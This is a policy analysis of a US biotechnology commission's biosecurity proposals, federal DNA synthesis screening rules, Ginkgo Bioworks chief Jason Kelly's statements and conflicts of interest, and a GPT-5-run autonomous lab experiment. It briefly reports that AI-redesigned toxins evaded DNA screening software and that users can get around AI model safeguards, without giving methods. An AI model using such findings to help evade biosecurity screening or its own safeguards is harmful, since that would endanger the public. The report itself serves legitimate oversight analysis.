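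The commissioners accused China of harvesting other countries' biological data while closing off its own. Their recommendation (4.2a) is fairly mild. Congress would hold hearings on a 2024 executive order and a 2024 law that restrict transfers of Americans' sensitive data to rival countries, and would add new powers if these measures fell short.

They also asked for at least $5 billion over five years for a research challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable" (4.3b). Biologists who redesign a cell often can't calculate in advance whether it will work, as engineers usually can with a bridge, so they have to make many versions and test them. In slides for the National Academies that April, NSCEB staff divided the goal into smaller problems, such as predicting an organism's traits from its genes and building a digital twin of a cell. Part of the money would be paid to teams only if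 they solved these problems.

### One body for biosafety and biosecurity

Section 4.4 begins by criticizing the government's methods, including the moratorium, which stops research that has outpaced oversight. Early genetic engineers paused their own work, and after ChatGPT's release many people in the AI industry called for a pause on large experiments. The commissioners argued that every unexpected stop wastes time and money and reduces public trust.

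They also found that fixed lists of dangerous organisms work when scientists already know how dangerous something is, but less well when it is new or poorly understood, as with AI-designed proteins.

Responsibility is also scattered across agencies. Several inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. The health department, the FBI and the White House share policy on synthetic DNA, and it took thirteen years to update the guidance on screening it. Perhaps the most damaging complaint is that the government does not routinely check whether its rules work, so it doesn't know how much safety they provide or how much research they prevent.

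The commissioners suggested a single new body and called the Department of Commerce the logical place for it, since the department promotes innovation and already contains NIST. The body would have five duties:

- It would look for emerging risks, with the help of laboratory tests, a whistleblower channel and a system for reporting problems without blame.
- It would fund safety research, including machine learning that judges how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence is.
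- It would spread good practice and train people.
- It would bring the rules together. That means enforcing gene synthesis screening, modernizing the list of dangerous organisms and licensing high-containment laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens.
- It would work with other countries on standards.

Licensing and enforcement would make the body a regulator, but it would also serve as "a resource to innovators" inside a department that promotes business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the commissioners did not explain how their body would avoid the same problem. They recommended only that Congress direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology (recommendation 4.4a), and they offered the new body as "one solution".

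### How a DNA order would change

ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, explains that federal guidance recommended that gene suppliers look for "sequences of concern", verify that customers were legitimate and keep records. This guidance was in place in February 2025, when the commission finished its research, but it was voluntary. If a start-up with private investors had ordered a gene from an American supplier, and part of the sequence resembled one from a dangerous virus, a careful supplier would have asked what the gene was for before deciding whether to ship it. If that supplier refused, the start-up could still have bought the gene from another that didn't check orders.

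Universities with federal grants faced somewhat stricter rules. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote under President Biden's order on AI, required grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it as a condition of federal life-science funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But according to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers themselves attested that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records.

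Under the commission's proposal, the new body would enforce screening, and careless suppliers would risk a civil penalty. Suppliers might also have software, paid for by the same body, to assess suspicious sequences that matched nothing on a list. Any high-containment laboratory that a start-up needed for its work would require a licence.

Much of this is inference from a few lines. The commissioners didn't specify how long a sequence must be before screening applies, or what the penalties would be. They also didn't say outright that the rules would cover privately funded buyers, but they presumably wanted to include everyone, since they complained that the existing frameworks were "limited to federal research".

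### What reached the final report

| White-paper option, January 2024 | Final report, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Collect and standardize biological data | Web of Biological Data and NIST standards |
| National network of cloud laboratories | Adopted (4.1d) |
| Supercomputing for biology | Partly, through six biotechnology centres at national laboratories (4.3a) |
| Analysis of global competition | Part of a broader Office of Global Competition Analysis (1.3a) |
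| Yearly intelligence assessment of AIxBio risks | Weaker: agencies would brief Congress on what they need to analyse biotechnology threats (3.3d) |
| Independent group to assess the risks of AI models | Weaker: the new body would look for risks in biotechnology generally |
| Guidance on publishing the code of risky models | Absent from the chapter on data and biosecurity |

The final report kept most of the options for promoting AI in biology but dropped most of those for overseeing AI models. Chapter 4 does not recommend that AI developers test a model for biological risk before releasing it, although Hopkins and colleagues had called for this a year earlier. The commissioners were closer to Hopkins and colleagues on gene synthesis, where both groups wanted enforcement.

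The commissioners had some reason to leave AI developers alone, because they had decided in 2023 that other government bodies should handle AI's general risks. But the misuse of AI to make pathogens is hardly a general risk, and a commission on biotechnology and national security was unusually well placed to say what developers should test for.

### Opening data and limiting misuse

AI models that learn from more good data will be better at designing medicines, and perhaps pathogens. The commissioners wanted the Web of Biological Data to have access controls from the start, in proportion to the data's sensitivity. However, they defined sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or a group. They also mentioned trade secrets, such as manufacturing conditions.

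Hopkins and colleagues most wanted to control data such as how easily a virus spreads or evades immunity, which doesn't identify anyone. The commissioners came closest to calling for such controls when they said that data on what a biological system does deserves "special consideration". They left most decisions about access to be made case by case, so the Web's managers could restrict dangerous data, but the plan contains no instruction to do so.

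Cloud laboratories raise a similar problem because they do much of the laboratory work for their users, and the difficulty of that work had reassured the staff in 2024. The commissioners' plan for the network leaves out the customer checks and experiment logs that the joint response had asked for. If the $5 billion challenge succeeds, engineering an organism will also take less skill.

These are not good reasons to abandon the plan. Most biological data has nothing to do with pandemics, and strict rules for the small dangerous part would place little burden on everyone else. The commissioners could have added such rules without giving up much of what they wanted.

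### How far AI raises the risk

The staff's reassurance that chatbots add little to an internet search now looks much less convincing. In May 2025, a month after the final report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and did not prove that the model could do this.

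The staff's concern about design tools has held up better. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the toxins, so the result does not show whether anyone could produce a working weapon.

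Neither case gives a probability of an attack, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2025. The main uncertainty now is how much AI helps in practice when someone still has to do the laboratory work.

The White House has begun to respond with a July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research. The policy calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting on risky work.

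### The new screening policy and its gap

Federal policy has moved closest to what the commissioners wanted on gene synthesis screening, though many others also asked for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, listed the commission's report alongside the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a letter from five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a mandate, since those that screen must compete with those that save money by not screening.

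In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

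The main improvement is that suppliers no longer vouch for themselves. NIST will set the standards and verify the screening services, while the health department, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to block jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

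The privately funded start-up in the example would still be outside the rules. Its supplier may screen every order if it also sells to universities, but a supplier with only private customers does not have to. The new policy leaves open the gap that the commissioners had complained about.

王 (2026) reports the reactions of several American specialists in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it has to do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover synthesizers already in use, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

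The government has not created the single body the commissioners proposed. NIST, the health department, the Department of Agriculture and the FBI all have a part in the new system. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening practice as the product of "reactive steps" by government and private groups, and the commissioners made much the same complaint.

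Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), already has a fifteen-page appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that a law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to American customers. But she warns that Congress may deadlock and that the industry may gain too much influence over its regulator.

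Two bipartisan screening bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one bill that covers all suppliers. Under NTI's proposal, the Department of Commerce would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. NIST is part of Commerce, so both jobs would go to the department the commissioners had favoured. The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI hopes a combined version will become law early in the next one.

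## What Kelly has said about AI and biological risk, 2021 to 2026

Kelly left the commission before it published its plans for biosecurity, and he seems to have said almost nothing in public about rules for AI models or DNA suppliers. In his 2024 testimony to Congress, he warned about AI and biological risk in a single sentence. He has said far more about what AI can do for biology, and about the danger of China achieving it first.

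He was already making the second argument before the commission existed. On 15 April 2021 he testified as Ginkgo's chief executive to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress. Kelly (2021), in *Testimony of Jason Kelly*, reported that China had spent twice as much as the United States on synthetic biology research in 2020. He wanted the federal government to spend more on research and training and to favour products made with biology in its purchasing. Above all, he wanted someone in government put in charge of a national biotechnology strategy, which is close to what the commission recommended four years later. He did not mention AI, and the biological threat he had in mind was the pandemic then under way.

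### The House testimony of March 2024

Kelly gave his fullest account of AI and biosecurity to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 7 March 2024. He was chair of the commission by then but said he was speaking for Ginkgo. In *Written Testimony of Jason Kelly*, Kelly (2024) first presented Ginkgo's automated laboratory as infrastructure for the industry, then turned to AI. He described biology as a language. Cells read a gene from start to finish, much as people read a paragraph, so he argued that an AI model that learned English from huge amounts of text should be able to learn DNA the same way. The difficulty, he said, is finding enough training data, because "there is no Library of Congress of biological data".

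Some of that data exists in nature, and laboratories have to produce the rest by experiment. Kelly therefore described Ginkgo's laboratory, the Foundry, as a "data factory" for AI. Ginkgo had partnered with Google Cloud the previous summer to build models from its data, and Kelly expected a new building to increase Ginkgo's data output at least tenfold.

In the second half, he wrote that travel, urban growth and deforestation were making natural outbreaks more likely, and that advances in biotechnology and AI "also raise concerns about new biological risks, whether accidental or intentional". He didn't say which kinds of AI worried him, who might misuse them or how. *How AI is Supercharging Biosecurity*, a blog post from the same period by his company, Ginkgo Bioworks, was a little blunter. It said AI was making biology easier to engineer "for everyone, including malicious actors".

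Kelly used cybersecurity as his model for dealing with the risks. Early computing consisted of separate systems that were hard to protect. Large platforms then brought standard protocols, regular updates, controlled access and constant monitoring for threats. He suggested that biotechnology could develop the same way as work moved from scattered laboratories to large shared ones like Ginkgo's.

This argument has some merit, because a single large laboratory can check every order it receives, which nobody can do across thousands of separate benches. Of the protections Kelly listed, controlled access matters most for preventing misuse, but he did not explain how Ginkgo decided whose experiments to run. Instead, he turned to tools that detect a threat once it exists.

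Ginkgo was developing one of these tools with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It uses AI to judge whether someone has engineered a microbe. According to the company's blog post, the software compares a sample's genome with those of known pathogens, looks for common traces of genetic engineering, and ranks the suspicious stretches for human analysts. Ginkgo and IARPA were also working on a cellular "flight recorder", a microbe that records its gene activity so that investigators can reconstruct where it has been.

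The other main tool, monitoring stations that Ginkgo called bioradars, was already in use. Ginkgo tested wastewater from aircraft at six US airports and had programmes with governments or airlines in Ukraine, Qatar and Rwanda. Kelly's best evidence for the stations was a COVID-19 variant that Ginkgo found entering the United States 42 days before it appeared in clinics there.

He also argued that governments should not buy such services from China. He said Ginkgo's staff saw the Chinese genomics company BGI "everywhere" abroad, apparently supplying equipment and services for free. He said biological risks were too serious to leave detection to "untrusted partners".

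### What early detection can do against an attack

If cases double every week, an outbreak grows 64-fold in 42 days, so early warning could greatly reduce the number of people a government has to treat or isolate. However, Kelly's 42-day figure comes from one variant of a virus that laboratories around the world were already looking for. He did not say how typical that figure was, and he gave no example of a warning that had changed what anyone did.

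A deliberate attack would be harder to catch. Airport monitoring can detect a pathogen only after infected people have shed it into a plane's wastewater, and by then the attack has partly succeeded. An attacker who released a virus inside the United States would bypass arriving flights. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so travellers wouldn't carry it through an airport as they do COVID-19. A purified toxin may contain no DNA to sequence.

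The tool for spotting engineered microbes has different limits. It would not flag a natural strain that someone had released on purpose. Comparison with known pathogens presumably also works less well for designs that are less like anything in nature, and AI design tools may produce such designs. A positive result also can't distinguish an attack from a laboratory accident. Kelly was careful about this, writing only that an engineered virus might have come from a laboratory or been made intentionally.

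Ginkgo also hoped that the ability to trace an engineered pathogen would deter attackers. That is plausible for a government that fears retaliation, but much less so for a small group that wants people to know what it did. Detection is still worth paying for because it also helps against natural outbreaks. But it can't replace screening DNA orders or checking who uses a laboratory, because those measures are meant to stop anyone from making the pathogen in the first place.

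### Kelly as chair, and the remarks that were Rozo's

Later that month Kelly and Rozo gave a joint interview as chair and vice chair to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The first half appeared on 25 March in *Biotech 101* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2024). Kelly explained that researchers train a model on DNA by hiding part of a gene, asking the model to predict the missing letters, adjusting it when it is wrong, and repeating this billions of times. He predicted that AI would become "dramatically superhuman" at designing DNA long before it became so at drafting contracts, because people invented contracts and nobody reads DNA fluently.

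In the second half, ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*, he said biology had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment" and that this needed to happen in the United States first. He said the field lacked labelled data, meaning genes paired with a description of what each one does. He wanted the government to help create public datasets, because no venture capitalist would pay for something that benefits everyone. Researchers could then work on them "permissionless", without government approval.

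Kelly did not discuss whether a model with superhuman skill at designing DNA would also be good at designing harmful DNA, though it presumably would. Only Rozo talked about weapons in the interview. When the host asked about China having his DNA, she warned that large collections of genetic data could help someone develop biological weapons that evade detection. She thought AI was still some way from designing a whole virus.

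In about June 2024, Kelly wrote an article for the biotechnology industry's news site with a similar emphasis to his half of the interview. Writing as chair, he said Congress had created the commission to make sure the United States reached the ChatGPT moment first and was "prepared to meet it". He mentioned safeguarding Americans and developing biotechnology responsibly, but named no particular danger from AI.

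On 5 June he told the industry's convention in San Diego that enabling technologies took up 70 percent of "our effort" and national security the other 30 percent, according to the trade association's newsletter (BIO, 2024). The newsletter introduced him as Ginkgo's chief executive, so "our" may not refer to the commission.

After leaving the commission, Kelly spoke at a Hudson Institute event on 9 June 2025 with Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee when Kelly testified. The event announcement, Hudson Institute's *Why the US Needs to Win the Biotechnology Race against the CCP* (2025), accuses China of working on genetically selective bioweapons and calls Kelly a leading expert on such programmes. Those are the think tank's words, not evidence of what Kelly said or believes.

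### The experiment with OpenAI

In February 2026 Ginkgo's laboratory became part of the debate about AI and biological risk. OpenAI had connected GPT-5 to the laboratory's robots in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, combines DNA with machinery extracted from bacteria to make a protein without living cells. The test protein glows green, so it is easy to measure.

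GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, the robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports six rounds, more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates, and a 40 percent fall in the cost of the protein. The scientific paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, instead counts 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds, and gives 36,000 as the total for the whole project. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford.

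Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the Stanford paper, and also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so it is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The $422 figure also comes from follow-up tests that staff did by hand in small tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the same mixture produced less than a tenth as much protein per litre. Another of GPT-5's mixtures did much better in the plates, at nearly three times the estimated benchmark, and was almost as cheap in tubes.

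All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work, and Ginkgo sells the improved mixture. But Jewett, whose benchmark they beat, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The result may not hold for every protein. Smith and colleagues tried one mixture on twelve other proteins and detected nine, six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

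Ginkgo's staff did much of the work. They wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 could suggest new ingredients, but staff decided what to buy. Software rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't physically carry out, but two faulty plates got through, one because GPT-5 had specified a negative amount of water.

These checks tested whether an experiment would run. Smith and colleagues describe no screening for dangerous biology, and this project hardly needed any, since the protein is harmless and people controlled the ingredients. OpenAI acknowledged that the results "may have implications for biosecurity", which it said it would assess and reduce under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Within a month, Ginkgo opened a laboratory where customers choose the experiments, which makes dangerous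 work harder to rule out.

### An open laboratory and its critics

Ginkgo launched its cloud laboratory on 2 March 2026, with experiments starting at $39. Three weeks later the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital released *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a long podcast interview with Kelly. He said GPT-5 had won because it could keep running experiments, not because it was so smart. He thought AI scientists would beat human ones even if they were less intelligent, since they can work all day and share every result. His reading of the experiment is fair, but it leaves out the better materials and the Stanford paper.

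He also said that over the previous two years Ginkgo had largely given up on designing biology with AI so that it could concentrate on making laboratory work faster and cheaper. The change matters for biosecurity because Ginkgo now wants to automate the hands-on skill that had reassured the commission's staff in 2024.

Kelly brought up his time as chair in the interview to make a point about China. He said that Chinese scientists are as good as American ones and cost less, so the United States needs robots and AI to keep up. He claimed that China's share of the new drugs that large companies buy from start-ups had risen from under 5 percent to over 40 percent in three years. The security risk he described was technological surprise, as when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

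Neither Kelly nor his interviewers raised misuse. He complained that laboratories are "gatekept" and hoped that ordinary people, including children, would one day order experiments that an AI model had helped them design. Some limits on access exist because laboratories are expensive and others exist for safety, but he did not distinguish between them. The biosecurity groups that wrote to the commission in 2024 had wanted cloud laboratories to verify their users and keep logs.

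Ginkgo's service limits the danger by giving customers data and no physical samples, so nobody can order a pathogen by post. The data could still help someone improve a protein or a procedure elsewhere. The protection also doesn't apply to laboratories that Ginkgo builds for others, such as the one at the drug company Novo's new site near Boston that Chowdhry describes in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site*. Those customers are reputable, but they will have to do their own checking.

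The scientist Stephen Turner has been the most direct critic. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise warns leading scientist* reported his warning that AI was lowering the barriers to biological engineering, using the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment as its example. It added that, according to research, users can get around the safeguards on AI models.

Turner returned to the subject that November, after scientists in Shanghai built a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) argued that operational safety is different from biosecurity, because a laboratory can work perfectly and still carry out a dangerous request. The system also contains expertise that the requester may lack. Turner noted, however, that the Shanghai study did not show that novices could do dangerous work. The Ginkgo experiment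 did not show this either, because dozens of specialists kept it running.

Kelly is not known to have replied publicly, or to have commented on testing AI models for biological risk, vetting the customers of autonomous laboratories or making DNA screening compulsory. The closest is a promise in the interim report, which he introduced as chair, to look at best practices for screening.

Kelly's near silence on safeguards is odder given Ginkgo's own work on biosecurity. The company wrote in its blog post that it wanted biosecurity to be an intrinsic part of what it offers, and it had experience with screening well before Kelly joined the commission. IEEE Spectrum's *Synthetic Biology Behemoth Aims to Police Its Own Industry* reports that Ginkgo won government contracts worth up to $64 million to develop biosecurity products, chiefly better screening algorithms.

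### Kelly's arguments, the commission's proposals and Ginkgo's business

In his House testimony, Kelly argued for four things that Ginkgo sold or stood to gain from, though the testimony has no formal list of requests. The commission later recommended versions of three of the four.

| Kelly's argument, March 2024 | What the commission proposed | Ginkgo's interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs far more biological data | Web of Biological Data and standards for AI-ready data | Sells biological data |
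| Large automated laboratories are national infrastructure | A network of cloud laboratories | Its main business since 2026 |
| The country should not rely on Chinese suppliers | A ban on certain Chinese suppliers | Offers an American alternative for some services |
| Airport monitoring is essential | Wastewater monitoring, mentioned in 2023 but not among the duties of the proposed biosafety body | Ran such a network until April 2026 |

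So Ginkgo had a lot to gain from advice its chief executive helped prepare, as the critics of 2023 had feared. The table can't show why the commission gave that advice. Kelly had been calling for a national strategy since 2021, and many people with no stake in Ginkgo wanted better data and less dependence on China. Public datasets could even hurt Ginkgo, which sells private ones, although it might be paid to produce the public ones.

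Kelly's early departure is only a partial defence. He had no vote on the final report, but he chaired the commission for most of the research, and the idea of a cloud laboratory network dates from his time as chair. A record showing who argued for the network and whether Kelly recused himself would be much better evidence than the dates.

Ginkgo has meanwhile won a $47 million contract to supply robots to a Department of Energy laboratory in Washington State, according to TBPN Digest's *Jason Kelly on Ginkgo Bioworks* (2026). The contract is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to bring AI into science, rather than the network the commission wanted the National Science Foundation to run.

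Ginkgo Bioworks no longer owns the business that Kelly promoted most strongly as a defence against biological threats. In 2024 he told Congress that bioradars were "absolutely essential to biosecurity". In 2026 Ginkgo announced the sale of its biosecurity arm, which it called "non-core". On that day's earnings call, Kelly said the sale would let him put the company's money into autonomous laboratories and bring in others to invest in biosecurity.

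The monitoring continued, and by 2025 the network covered eleven airports, four of them outside the United States, according to Ginkgo Biosecurity. Its new owner launched it as a separate company in April 2026 with $60 million in growth capital, some of it from the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (Perimeter Systems, 2026). Benzinga's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Spin Off Biosecurity Business To Investor Consortium* (2026) reported that Ginkgo took a minority stake as payment. While it keeps that stake, Ginkgo would still benefit from more federal spending on biosurveillance, though by much less than when Kelly was chair.
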